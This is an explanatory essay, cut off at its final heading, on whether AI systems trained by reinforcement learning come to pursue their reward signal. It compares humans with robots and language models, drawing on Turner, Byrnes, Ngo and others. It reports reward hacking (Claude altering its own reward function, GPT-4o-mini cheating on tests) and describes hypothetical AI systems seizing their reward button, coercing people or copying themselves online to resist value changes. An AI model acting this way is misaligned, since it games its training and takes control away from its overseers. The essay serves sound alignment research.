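# Observability and control of the reward signal in humans and in trained AI systems

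## The argument from hidden reward signals

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries things out, receives a number called the reward signal after each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high numbers. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way, and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to describe how animals and people learn. Such a learner could in principle come to want the number itself and lose interest in what it stood for. Most people seem not to have done this. They want food, friends and sleep, and few think about the brain circuits that make these things reinforcing. AI safety researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Doubters point out that people can neither read nor edit the signals that train their brains, whereas an AI system may have access to the code that scores it.

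### How a reward signal trains a robot

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to put away trash. A supervisor in the next room watches through a ceiling camera and presses a button each time a piece of trash lands in the can. The computer that trains the robot records a 1 for each press and a 0 the rest of the time. Nobody shows the robot how to move its arm, and the supervisor doesn't reward particular movements. This follows the advice in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, to specify what the learner should achieve and leave open how it does so.

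The policy is the trained system inside the robot that turns observations, such as the robot's camera images and joint positions, into actions. The reward function is the rule or mechanism that computes the reward signal. Here, it consists of the supervisor's judgement and the button. A grader is a person, program or model that does this kind of scoring.

A press comes at the end of a long chain of events. The robot turned left, rolled past a cushion, closed its gripper on a wrapper, crossed the room and let go. Credit assignment is the step in learning that decides which of these the press will strengthen. In one common family of methods, policy gradients, the training computer nudges each adjustable number θ in the policy by

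Δθ = α (G − b) ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇θ gives the direction to move θ to make that action more probable. G is the total reward that followed the action, usually with later rewards counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a press on the third step counts as 0.81. The baseline b is the training process's estimate of the reward, and α sets the size of the update. The difference G − b is a form of reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected.

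If the robot has averaged 0.4 on its runs, a run that scores 1 gives a difference of +0.6, and every action in it, including the pointless left turn, becomes slightly more likely in similar situations. A run that scores 0 gives a difference of −0.4 and makes its actions less likely. Left turns occur about as often in bad runs as in good ones, so over thousands of runs the nudges to them roughly cancel, unlike the nudges to gripping wrappers.

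Vladimir Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, bases an argument on the fact that a policy π(a | s) chooses each action without access to the reward, which is used only afterwards to adjust the policy. High scores in training therefore do not show what the trained policy pursues, if it pursues anything. Mikulik imagines an agent that learns to escape from mazes whose exit doors are always red. In a new maze with blue doors and stray red objects, the agent might competently head for the red objects instead of the doors.

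It is less clear what counts as reward in a brain. The best-known match, described by Schultz, Dayan and Montague in 1997, is between dopamine and the prediction error, but that error is a difference between two quantities, so the match does not identify the reward itself. De Font-Reaulx (2026) considers the candidates in *Evidentialism about Reward*. Innate signals triggered by food, sex or injury fit the learning equations well, yet if people ultimately aim at those signals, then science and love are only means of getting them. A person's own goals, such as a child's flourishing, look more like what people aim at, but they have to be acquired, presumably by learning, and that learning would need a target of its own. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the innate signals are evidence about value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance, and that people aim at the value.

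### Seeing the signal and changing it

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* treats the computation of reward as part of the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. The chapter on finite Markov decision processes applies this even to rewards computed inside an animal's body, so the "agent" in a person is only part of the person. The usual formal picture therefore assumes that the agent lacks this control, and it does not fit a robot that can reach its own reward button.

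Observability is how far an agent can perceive, know or infer its reward signal and how the signal is computed. These come apart in practice:

- *Perceiving the signal while acting.* The engineer fixes a lamp in the robot's field of view and wires it to light up at each press. The reward is now one of the things the policy observes.
- *Knowing how it is computed.* There is no lamp, but the robot has the supervisor's written instructions: press when trash drops into the can, ignore everything else. It can predict presses that it never sees.
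- *Inferring it from consequences.* The robot has neither lamp nor instructions. It does keep a memory of past weeks, in which it reached for wrappers more and more often and for cushions less and less, and it could work out from this that something has been rewarding the wrappers.

Knowing how a reward signal works is different from being able to observe it. Someone can see a lamp light up without knowing why, or read the instructions without learning whether the last run earned anything. Similarly, a neuroscientist may know a lot about how dopamine neurons respond but have no readout of their own.

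Control needs similar care. Every learner has the ordinary kind of influence over its reward, since it can do the task. The argument about people and AI systems concerns the other routes, for which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, supply a useful formal picture. Simplified, it is

reward = R(O(S))

where S is the true state of the room, O is what the ceiling camera conveys of it, and R is the reward function. Putting away trash changes S. If the robot tapes a photograph of a full trash can over the camera lens, it changes O: the supervisor judges exactly as before, from a false picture. If it talks the supervisor into pressing for something easier, it changes R. It could also write a row of 1s into the training computer's log, which leaves the room, the camera and the supervisor as they were and replaces only the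 recorded number.

Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for interference with O or R. They treat a program's source code and its output together, so forging the log counts as changing R. Their human examples cover both kinds of tampering. Virtual reality feeds the brain's reward function a false scene, while pleasure-giving drugs act on the reward more directly. They add that tampering is useful to an agent only if the agent can make the change and the change raises the reward it observes. This condition applies to agents that optimise observed reward. Whether a trained policy is such an agent is a separate question, to which Mikulik's point about access is relevant.

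### Reward-seeking, reward hacking and wireheading

Writers on this subject often run these terms together. They answer different questions about the robot.

In reward hacking, the robot satisfies the supervisor's rule as written, but in a way the engineer did not intend. For example, it tips the can over, picks up the same wrappers and puts them back, and collects a press for each one. The robot does not need to represent the supervisor to learn this, because credit assignment would strengthen tipping the can as readily as anything else that comes before a press. In a well-known case, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race.

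*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A "belief" here is an internal representation on which the policy's actions depend. The definition therefore excludes a policy that collects reward without representing a grader. Suppose an engineer asks a robot to put away trash, and a supervisor presses a button to reward it. While the supervisor rewards what the engineer wants, observers can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether it is reward-seeking. But if it gets convincing evidence that the supervisor now rewards lining up shoes, while the engineer still asks for trash to be put away, a reward-seeking robot will line up shoes. Højmark and colleagues use the same principle to measure reward-seeking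 in language models, giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader and comparing what the copies do.

They count a policy as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A robot that wanted presses would count, and so would a robot that wanted only to avoid retraining and so kept its supervisor happy. They also allow that a model may be reward-seeking on some kinds of task but not others.

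Wireheading depends on where the agent acts, as when the robot rolls into the next room and leans on the button. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, defines wireheading as an agent directly stimulating its reward mechanism instead of achieving its goals in the world. The site traces the word to experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. Some writers use the word more broadly, to include the photograph on the lens.

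A robot might wirehead without seeking reward. It could bump into the button by accident early in training, and credit assignment would then make it more likely to roll that way again. The combinations look like this:

| What the robot does | Reward-seeking | Reward hacking | Wireheading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts trash in the can from trained habit | no | no | no |
| Puts trash in the can because it expects a press | yes | no | no |
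| Empties and refills the can from trained habit | no | yes | no |
| Empties and refills the can because it expects presses | yes | yes | no |
| Leans on the button from a habit that began with an accident | no | yes | yes |
| Leans on the button because it expects the reward | yes | yes | yes |

### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the case against drawing comfort from human behaviour runs as follows.

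1. People learn partly from reward: signals in the brain strengthen some of their thoughts and actions and weaken others.
2. People rarely pursue the reward signal itself.
3. They refrain because they can neither perceive the signal nor alter it.
4. Some AI systems can perceive their reward signal, or alter it, or both.
5. Human restraint is therefore weak evidence about how those systems will behave.

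The argument depends mostly on step 3. If the biscuits are still in the cupboard because someone locked it, we can't infer that they would still be there if the cupboard were open. The conclusion is only that the human record is a poor reason to expect that an AI system with access to its reward won't pursue it, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will.

Step 3 combines two explanations that could hold separately. If people cannot perceive the signal, they may never form a desire for it. Mikulik states this more generally, writing that "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to." If people cannot alter the signal, someone who did desire it could not act on that desire. Brian Tomasik, who writes essays on reducing suffering, gives an explanation of the second kind, suggesting that some agents may avoid wireheading because they do not know how to do it. His alternative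 explanation is that others are clever enough to see that wireheading would leave their present goals less satisfied. He calls the whole argument speculative.

That rival is close to the view that people refuse direct reward because of what they value. Someone who cares about their dog can foresee that it would go unfed if they spent their life on the electrode, so they refuse the electrode for the dog's sake. People who hold this view accept that reward shaped the caring, but they dispute step 3. They think people would still hold back even if they could see the signal fully and had a switch within reach, so an AI system that had come to care about tidy rooms before it understood the button might hold back too.

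Others hold that agents come to want what they can see. They accept the part of step 3 about perception but would qualify step 2, since people do pursue pleasure and avoid pain, which they can feel. They mainly dispute step 4. In an ordinary training run, the policy receives images or text, while the reward goes to the process that updates the policy. Even a policy that has read its grader's code does not perceive the reward as it acts. They would accept step 4 for a robot with a lamp in its field of view.

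Another view is that training selects whatever scores well, whether or not the policy ever sees the score. On this view, wherever the grader makes mistakes, a policy that aims at the grader's verdict will outscore one that aims only at the task. Proponents dispute step 3 because they do not think visibility is decisive. They also read step 1 narrowly, because they think reward during a person's lifetime explains only part of human motivation and evolution had a long time to make people care about the world outside their heads. They can still accept step 5, because people and trained policies came about in such different ways.

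## The view that people refuse direct reward because of what they value

The dog owner's reason for refusing the electrode is central to Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay argues that reinforcement learning with neural networks will not, in general, produce agents that care mainly about their reward signal. It calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if the agent reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing a grader, which Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking requires.

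### What a reward strengthens

Turner's main example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends. When they take a bite, the taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite. Those thoughts were that the shop was nearby, that it would be fun to see their friends, and that it was time to get their wallet out. None of them were about reward, so the person becomes slightly more inclined to see friends and visit pizza shops. If they had been thinking about how the pizza would activate their reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and enough such evenings might make them care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this is a route to wireheading but sees no reason to expect most learners to take it.

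The trash-collecting robot is a similar case, since its policy is presumably processing wrappers and cans, not reward, while it earns button presses. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes the updates to its policy. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", to remove the word's pleasant associations, and then asks why the robot would want one. Pressing the button would make it more likely to press again, and nothing in its history has made it want that. Turner later made the same objection to an OpenAI analogy about people who already want money, whereas an AI system is initially updated by reward without wanting it.

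All this relies on a guess about what happens inside a network during training. Turner is unsure whether English sentences about pizza or trash fairly describe what a gradient update changes.

### Why an agent might leave the button alone

If the robot were merely indifferent to the button, it might still press it out of curiosity. The argument from preserving one's values gives it a reason not to. By the time the robot understands the button, thousands of presses have made it care about tidy rooms. It can predict that if it pressed the button itself, it would gradually come to care about pressing and would leave the trash on the floor. It still cares about tidy rooms, so it avoids the button. Turner thinks most goals support this reasoning, since an agent that stops caring about a goal will usually stop achieving it, and writes that "this is why people usually don't wirehead."

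On this account, access alone should not make an AI system seek reward, but the system might still use the access for another purpose. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in a footnote that the AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse. Pope classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. It would still be a serious problem for the engineer if the robot barricaded the supervisor's room to keep anyone from changing its preference for tidiness.

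Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, defends a more cautious version in the comments on the essay. An agent that has come to want the task might avoid situations where reward no longer depends on doing the task, much as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs. Byrnes assumes the agent is by then smart, self-aware and in control of its situation, and claims only that such an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

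### Why convergence theorems do not force the agent to try it

There are proofs that certain reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward. If pressing the button pays best, it might seem that a trained agent must end up pressing it. Turner replies by looking at what the proofs assume, taking value iteration as the example. This algorithm keeps an estimate V of how much future reward each state offers and repeatedly updates it:

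V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world gives a reward of 1,000 on the eleventh step of the journey, while staying at home gives 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the drug is worth about 349 today and staying at home is worth 10. After enough updates, the high value spreads back to the traveller's home, and the policy selects the journey. Turner points out that if human learning worked like this, it could force anyone to become a drug addict.

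The calculation goes through because value iteration covers every state, whether or not the agent has been there. Algorithms that learn from experience generally get such guarantees only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A real agent that did so would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to realistic agents, "even in spirit". Policy gradients show the gap clearly. In the simplest case, where each action has its own adjustable score, the average push towards an action is

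π(a | s) × (average reward after a − average reward overall)

If the robot presses the button once in a million choices, and a press earns 100 where its usual behaviour earns 1, the average push toward pressing it is only about 0.0001 per choice. The robot has about a 1% chance of pressing the button at all in 10,000 choices.

An agent with foresight could lower those odds further. In the discussion under the essay, Turner describes an agent that has learned to like raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and faces a maze containing a blueberry that gives 100. It foresees that eating the blueberry would retrain it to want blueberries, so it avoids that update by staying out of the maze. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, finds this bizarre, because an agent that can predict its own updates can also predict its reward. He bets that EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned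 model of its environment, would go for the blueberry.

They disagree about what the agent uses to score its plans. If it uses predicted reward, it will seek the blueberry, and if it uses the values it has already learned, it may stay out of the maze. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model. People do plan, so the argument extends to them only if we also assume that they judge their plans by what they have come to care about.

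An agent might still find the button, even if it isn't guaranteed to. Daniel Filan argues in the comments that a varied training environment should reward the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, which pushes the agent towards whichever reachable situation gives the most reward. Turner replies that bad experiences would refine this habit. Turner is curious about maths and art, for example, but not about trying a life of crime.

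### Keeping the button out of reach at first

Turner advises keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can model the effects of pressing it, so that an accidental press doesn't start a habit. A footnote compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib. This is a large concession, because a newly built robot has no settled values to protect and can't foresee what a press would do to it, so Turner's account gives no reason to expect it to refrain. Control over the reward signal is therefore dangerous early in training even if Turner is right.

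The concession also limits what we can learn from people. Babies cannot directly activate their reward circuitry, and most people who encounter strong drugs do so after many years of caring about other things, so human upbringing roughly follows Turner's advice. If adults with access hold back, that is evidence about learners who got access late, not about an AI system that can edit its own tests from the first day of training.

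Charlie Steiner proposed an experiment in the comments. An agent in a small grid world does a simple task near its starting point. Later in each episode, an automatic system sets a distant row of buttons, whose final pattern determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the system sets the pattern according to whether the agent did the task, and in the rest it sets a random pattern. Steiner predicted that a plain policy-gradient agent would almost never learn to use the buttons if careless presses were very harmful, but that a sizeable fraction of such agents would if careless presses did little harm. Steiner expected a sizeable fraction of agents that plan with a model to learn it even when mistakes were very harmful. Turner replied that these sounded like predictions Turner would make too. They disagreed about Agent57, a DeepMind program built to explore difficult Atari games. Steiner thought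 it would learn what the buttons did and then keep pressing them, and Turner doubted it.

The advice also assumes that an engineer can separate the button from the task. Lukas Finnveden describes an AI trained on human feedback, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the person will rate highest. Such an agent meets the temptation in almost every task, so keeping it away from a button does not help. Byrnes replies that a slightly higher score does not always decide what a network learns, because training methods can also favour a policy for other reasons, such as simplicity. That may be so, but this defence does not rely on the agent's wish to stay as it is.

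### Drugs, rich food and pleasure

Some people do seek direct reward when they can get it. In the comments, Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, says he finds it alarming that heroin addiction happens at all, and adds that avoiding heroin because other people warn against it is not a strategy that scales to superintelligence. Turner is less sure that the strategy fails to scale, since almost any agent, whatever it values, would benefit from being told how pressing the button would change it.

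Another commenter thinks that delicious food is a better example than drugs because it is legal, socially acceptable and widely available. Turner agrees that this slightly raises the chance of an AI caring a lot about reward, but replies that most people don't organise their lives around food. The essay itself says that some people do care about reward for its own sake. Turner expects intelligent agents to come to value reward, but less than the things they learned to value first.

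One of the essay's footnotes is in tension with the rest. Turner thinks that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is very close to the choice that defines a reward optimizer. A single choice doesn't establish a reliable pattern, and pleasure may not be the brain's reward signal; Turner admits not knowing how the two are related. But if they are different, people who refuse pleasure-giving drugs are not clearly refusing reward either.

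People may also avoid drugs because drugs are a bad way to get reward. A commenter on Turner's 2025 follow-up to the essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, suggests that this is largely why those who avoid drugs do so, and expects that many people would try wireheading if they could do it reliably. Someone who wanted only reward would have good reason to turn down heroin, because it would harm their health and reduce their later pleasure. The fact that people avoid drugs is therefore consistent with both this explanation and Turner's. But someone who wanted only reward would have reason to accept a device that gave strong reward for life with no side effects, while Turner's account predicts that most people would still refuse it.

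Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questions whether people are a good model for AI systems. In an exchange with Byrnes, he says that the wish for one's children to succeed and the fear of death don't look like products of reinforcement alone. If people partly inherit the values that make them refuse the electrode, Turner may still be right about why they refuse it, but their refusal is weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning would give an AI system values of the same kind.

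### Wireheading without wanting reward

A system could also wirehead without wanting reward even if the behavior didn't start as an accidental habit. A commenter on the Alignment Forum made this more general point in September 2022 by separating the policy from the algorithm that trains it. One policy tidies the room, another rewrites the reward function, and a third writes a huge number into the memory register where the computer stores the reward. The register is a physical object, like a wrapper, and a policy could aim to fill it with a large number even if nobody had connected it to a training process. The commenter doubts that "caring about reward" means anything beyond caring about some such fact in the world. The training algorithm still strengthens whatever earns high numbers, which includes tampering with the register. Whether the robot learns to tamper depends on how powerful the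 algorithm is, how easy the tampering is, and which policies the network learns most readily.

Turner agreed with much of this, including the claim that people can often avoid temptations because the brain's reward circuitry is crude and the rest of the brain is clever. On this account, addiction begins when people fail to foresee what a drug will do to them. Given the reply, the argument from preserving one's values requires both that the robot not want reward and that it be able to steer its own training away from the register, as the raspberry agent steered away from the maze. In many training runs, engineers choose the tasks and set how much randomness goes into the agent's actions, so the agent is less able to avoid an experience than an adult is to avoid a drug.

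### What pretraining on text changes

The 2022 argument was also based on timing. Reward-seeking would probably have to gain strength before other goals took hold to become an agent's main goal, but an agent would know nothing about reward early in training. People seem to fit this pattern, because they value their friends and interests long before they learn about the brain's reward system. In his 2025 follow-up, Turner withdraws this argument for language models. Developers first pretrain these models on large amounts of text, some of which discusses reward and reinforcement learning. Thoughts about reward may therefore occur from the start of reinforcement learning, and reward can strengthen them like any others.

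This removes Turner's main reason for thinking a language model would learn about reward too late to make it a goal. Two other claims still stand: a thought has to occur before reward can strengthen it, and training on reward doesn't by definition produce an agent that wants reward. But researchers now have to measure whether thoughts about reward occur, and how often.

Pretrained models only partly fit the argument that an agent would refuse direct reward to preserve its values. A pretrained model may already be able to predict what pressing a reward button would do to it, which is Turner's condition for letting an agent near one. The argument also requires the model to care about something other than reward by the time it encounters the button. Earlier training may have given it such values, but the example of the robot and its thousands of wrappers no longer explains where they came from.

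*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to explore how much the starting point matters. It divides a system's attempts at tasks into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The share p of the former changes roughly as in the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

change in p ∝ p(1 − p)(S − L)

where S is the average reward of the attempts that involve such reasoning and L that of the others. If p is zero it stays at zero, however large S is, which is close to how Turner saw early training in 2022. If p is 0.01 and S is larger than L, reward-seeking spreads, though at first about 25 times more slowly than it would from p = 0.5.

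In the toy model, a wider variety of training tasks can make up for a small starting share, because the habit of asking what earns reward carries over from one task to the next. Turner's original essay mentioned that solving mazes and writing sonnets might both strengthen thoughts about reward, with each task otherwise strengthening only the skills specific to it. The result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments to check such assumptions in language models.

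Some evidence suggests that training can strengthen a model's thoughts about a test even when every answer it trains on is honest. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a prompt that encouraged cheating on the tests. They kept only the solutions that didn't cheat, removed the encouragement from the prompt, and trained the model on the resulting examples. It then cheated more often than before. About half of the reasoning in the training examples mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. GPT-4.1, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less after training on the same examples, but still more than it did after standard training.

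Turner counts this as a success for the idea that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers trained the model to reproduce the written reasoning itself. As one commenter notes, an update that makes an answer more likely could do so through a different computation from the one that produced it.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and sees the reward hacking of 2025 models, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, as a different phenomenon. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, Claude altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. That fits the prediction, but the rate could be low either because the model preferred its other goals or because it never considered the change. Turner has said the prediction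 would be wrong if a published result showed a system that, after standard training, chooses a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, and tries to influence the signal itself.

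## The view that agents come to want what they can see

A model may leave its reward function alone because the idea of changing it never comes up. Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, suggests that reward might be slow to become a goal because a policy doesn't observe it during an episode (one attempt at a task). In an online discussion with Paul Christiano and others, Ngo compared reward to genes. People readily come to care about their children, whom they can see, but much less readily about the genes their children carry.

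### What the policy doesn't see

Ngo applies the same reasoning to the brain. People care very little about how their reward centres connect to the rest of the brain. When they do want to influence those centres, it is for the sake of things they can feel, such as pleasure and relief from pain. A person's feeling of pleasure is then roughly like the trash-collecting robot's lamp, a perceptible sign that tends to accompany reward. This would explain Turner's guess that most people would take the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself, since they can perceive the pleasure and so can come to want it.

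If Ngo is right, ordinary AI training resembles the human case more than the argument from hidden reward signals implies. The robot without the lamp learns from a signal it doesn't perceive while acting, as a person does. Human behaviour would then be a better guide to this robot's behaviour than to that of a system that reads its score after each attempt and tries again.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the reward usually doesn't exist yet when the policy makes its choice. A racing agent can see the finish line as it decides to accelerate, but the reward for crossing it comes later. Credit assignment should therefore tend to strengthen decisions based on the finish line. Reward would most directly become the main goal if the agent based its decisions on an accurate prediction of reward before it came to rely on anything else.

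Ngo also thinks that reward is an awkward goal. For the robot, it could mean the supervisor's approval, the press of the button or the 1 in the log, which normally occur together during training. Once training ends, there may be no reward left to pursue. Ngo was criticising Ajeya Cotra's account of how training could lead to an AI takeover. Cotra doesn't see these problems as much of an obstacle. She can easily imagine an AI system estimating how much reward an episode would earn if developers sampled it for training, and puts the chance of a system caring about some version of reward at about 50%.

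Ngo specifically doubts that reward over the long term would become a policy's ultimate goal. Ngo expects that a capable policy with other long-term goals would work out that earning high reward serves them, and finds it plausible that a policy could want reward within the current episode. Højmark and colleagues would count all of these policies as reward-seeking if they acted on beliefs about their grader, so Ngo's argument offers little reassurance to an engineer who wants to know whether the robot will try to please its supervisor. Christiano also disputes the comparison with genes, because AI models will understand what reward is during training, whereas people didn't understand genes while they were evolving.

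### How a concept becomes desirable

Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives a more detailed account of why agents might come to want what they can see. It describes a learner that Byrnes thinks is similar to the human brain, with a model of the world and a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward a plan or situation will bring. The learner can't use its reward function to evaluate imagined events, so it has to learn what is rewarding by experience. When a reward differs from what it expected, a simple update rule changes the value of whatever it was thinking about, regardless of what those thoughts mean.

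The learner uses its value function to choose plans, and this bears on the earlier dispute about the raspberry agent. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would score the drug highly if they took it, but their value function scores the plan badly, so they don't take it. Some people go further and take medicines such as naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. In effect, they edit their own reward function to match their values.

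The reward signal can become one of the things such a learner wants. If someone is thinking about the signal when an unexpected reward arrives, the signal will get some of the credit. But food, friends and many other things also compete for that credit, and Byrnes suggests several reasons why they might get more of it.

Timing is one possible explanation for why an agent would come to want candy rather than the reward signal. If credit goes mainly to what slightly precedes a reward, the sight of a wrapped candy and its taste come early enough to receive it, while the reward signal arrives too late to predict itself.

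Byrnes calls another reason "finders keepers". Once a concept accurately predicts a reward, there is no prediction error left, so a later concept gets no credit for predicting the same reward. Psychologists call this blocking. For example, a child learns that candy is rewarding, and years later learns that candy works through certain signals in the brain. The thought of candy already predicts the reward by then, so the thought of those signals gets no credit.

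A standard rule from research on animal learning shows how this works:

change in value = learning rate × (reward − total predicted reward)

The total is the sum of the values of all the concepts the learner has in mind. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and a piece of candy gives a reward of 10. The first piece raises the value of candy from 0 to 2. The learner then predicts a reward of 2 from the second piece, so that piece adds 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6. After ten pieces the value is about 8.9, and after thirty it is almost exactly 10.

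The child grows up, reads about the brain signal, and thinks about it while eating candy. The concept of the signal is new and has a value of 0, so the total prediction is 10 + 0, the error is zero, and no values change. The adult can understand how candy works without wanting the signal any more than before.

An electrode that produces an unexpectedly large reward has a different effect. Suppose the adult expects no reward from it but receives a reward of 50, and is thinking about the brain signal when the current comes on.

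| Situation | Reward | Total predicted | Error | Change in value of the brain signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult eats candy after learning about the signal | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Child who somehow knows about the signal eats a first piece | 10 | 0 | 10 | +2 |
| Adult uses the electrode for the first time | 50 | 0 | 50 | +10 |

A single use makes the signal as desirable as candy became over a whole childhood. The child in the middle row shows that the order of learning matters too. If this child always has both concepts in mind, they gain value equally and reach 5 each.

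The calculation also shows that blocking fully protects the earlier desire only if that desire predicts reward without error. Suppose the robot's supervisor sometimes presses the button because a wrapper has slipped behind the can, out of the camera's view. The concept of trash in the can doesn't predict reward here, so the press is unexpected. If the robot was keeping track of what the supervisor could see, the concept of what the supervisor sees gains value. Christiano's argument for expecting reward-seeking starts from grader mistakes of this kind.

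Policy-gradient training has a similar effect. The update depends on the return minus the baseline, G − b, so if a robot reliably earns what the baseline predicts, further updates do little to change its reasons for acting. The candy rule is much simpler than a neural network, though. It gives each concept a separate value, whereas a network may store several concepts in overlapping parameters, so that changing one affects the others.

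Byrnes is less sure about the last reason, that learning may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract ideas when both predict the reward. As evidence, Byrnes contrasts the amygdala, whose predictions seem to use fairly simple sensory features, with parts of the prefrontal cortex that can draw on abstract knowledge. If trained systems have a similar bias, they are more likely to come to want a lamp they can see than a number in the training computer's log.

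For these reasons, Byrnes expects a weak wireheading drive, which is a desire for more reward if other things are equal. A strong drive would make reward the only thing the agent cared about. Byrnes thinks almost everyone has something like the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

This mechanism requires only that a concept be active shortly before a reward that the agent didn't fully expect. A language model could meet this condition without ever seeing its score, if it reasons about what its grader will check and then scores better than expected. Ngo's point about missing inputs is therefore less convincing for a policy that has read about training than for one that knows nothing about it.

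### A reward button in plain view

If this account is right, an engineer should be able to deliberately make an agent want a visible sign of reward. Byrnes describes such a plan in *Reward button alignment*. The programmers connect the agent's reward function to a physical button and let the agent watch a person press it. Once the agent wants more presses, they offer to press the button in exchange for work. In Byrnes's example, they give an AI $100,000 to invest and promise to press the button if it makes a billion dollars, after they spend a year checking whether it broke the law.

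The agent needs a few rewards from the button before this will work. Telling it that the button exists isn't enough, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. In the calculation above, a description of the electrode produces no reward and so no error, but one use produces a large error. Byrnes doesn't think the agent would need millions of presses, as a game-playing program might. Someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit, book a table and find a way around roadworks.

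The agent also has to see the button being pressed. A video feed shows it an event that reliably comes just before the reward, which makes credit assignment easy. Byrnes adds that the agent should already understand the world fairly well, that other rewards, such as those for curiosity, should be much smaller or switched off, and that the person with the button should keep their promises.

One commenter objected that people addicted to a drug often want to stop wanting it, so an AI trained with a reward button might also come to see its desire for button presses as foreign and try to remove it. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because they have many other innate drives competing with the drug. An AI whose designers had switched off every reward except the button would have no competing drives, so human regret about addiction is poor evidence of how it would regard its desire for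 presses.

Wanting the button pressed is different from wanting reward. Byrnes compares the desire for presses to wanting to eat when hungry, which also leads to reward but is a desire for food. Suppose someone secretly disconnects the button but leaves it on the wall. An agent that wants presses would still work to get one, while an agent that wants reward and knows about the disconnection would have no reason to seek presses and might look for a way to access the log. Byrnes thinks the agent in this setup would probably not come to want reward itself, but doesn't rule it out.

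The two desires could become more alike if the agent keeps learning. If it generalises too far at first and wants any red button pressed, it would find the ones that don't work disappointing, and after a few tries only the working one would still appeal to it. It might also build a second button and wire it to its own reward channel. Byrnes assumes that security measures stop this for a while, but not once the AI is superintelligent.

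Byrnes calls the whole proposal terrible, because a sufficiently capable agent would try to take control of the button. Byrnes can't say whether it would force people to press it, drug them so that they want to, or build a robot to press it. The agent picks a plan using its current value function, and experience corrects that function only after the agent has carried out the plan, which may be too late if the plan is irreversible.

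Byrnes thinks that he and Turner are both right, even though Turner's robot cares about tidy rooms and avoids the button. Turner denies that wanting the button is universal and unavoidable, while Byrnes claims only that an engineer who follows the instructions can produce it. Turner also has a different kind of system in mind, one trained by policy-gradient methods without a world model. The difference in training still matters. Turner's supervisor rewards the robot for putting away trash, so the robot sees trash before each reward, whereas Byrnes's agent sees the button being pressed.

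### What hiding the button would change

The obvious fix is to hide the reward button from the AI. In Byrnes's example, an AI writes an email and clicks "send". The programmers pause it, read the email and decide on a score, then restart it and deliver the reward immediately. The AI never sees a disapproving face or a hand moving towards a button. From its point of view, the reward follows directly from sending the email, so credit goes to that act. Byrnes suggests that sending a good email would feel satisfying in itself, much as swallowing food does to someone who is hungry.

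Hiding the button keeps the agent from coming to want it pressed, but the programmers can still misjudge its emails. If they give a misleading email the same score as an honest one, the AI learns to value seeming to do the task, and learns that getting caught, rather than misbehaving, is bad. Byrnes expects a powerful agent trained this way to want a copy of itself on the internet, where it could gather money and power for whatever it was trying to do.

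A commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that by the time the AI discovered the hidden button, it might care about the work and leave the button alone for Turner's reasons. But the commenter admitted that the AI might prefer the button because it gives more reward, and compared such an AI to students who stop cheating only while the teacher is in the room. Byrnes agrees that an AI that valued the task for its own sake would be much better than one that worked for button presses, but thinks this is harder to achieve than Turner or the commenter supposes.

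### A planner that tests where its reward comes from

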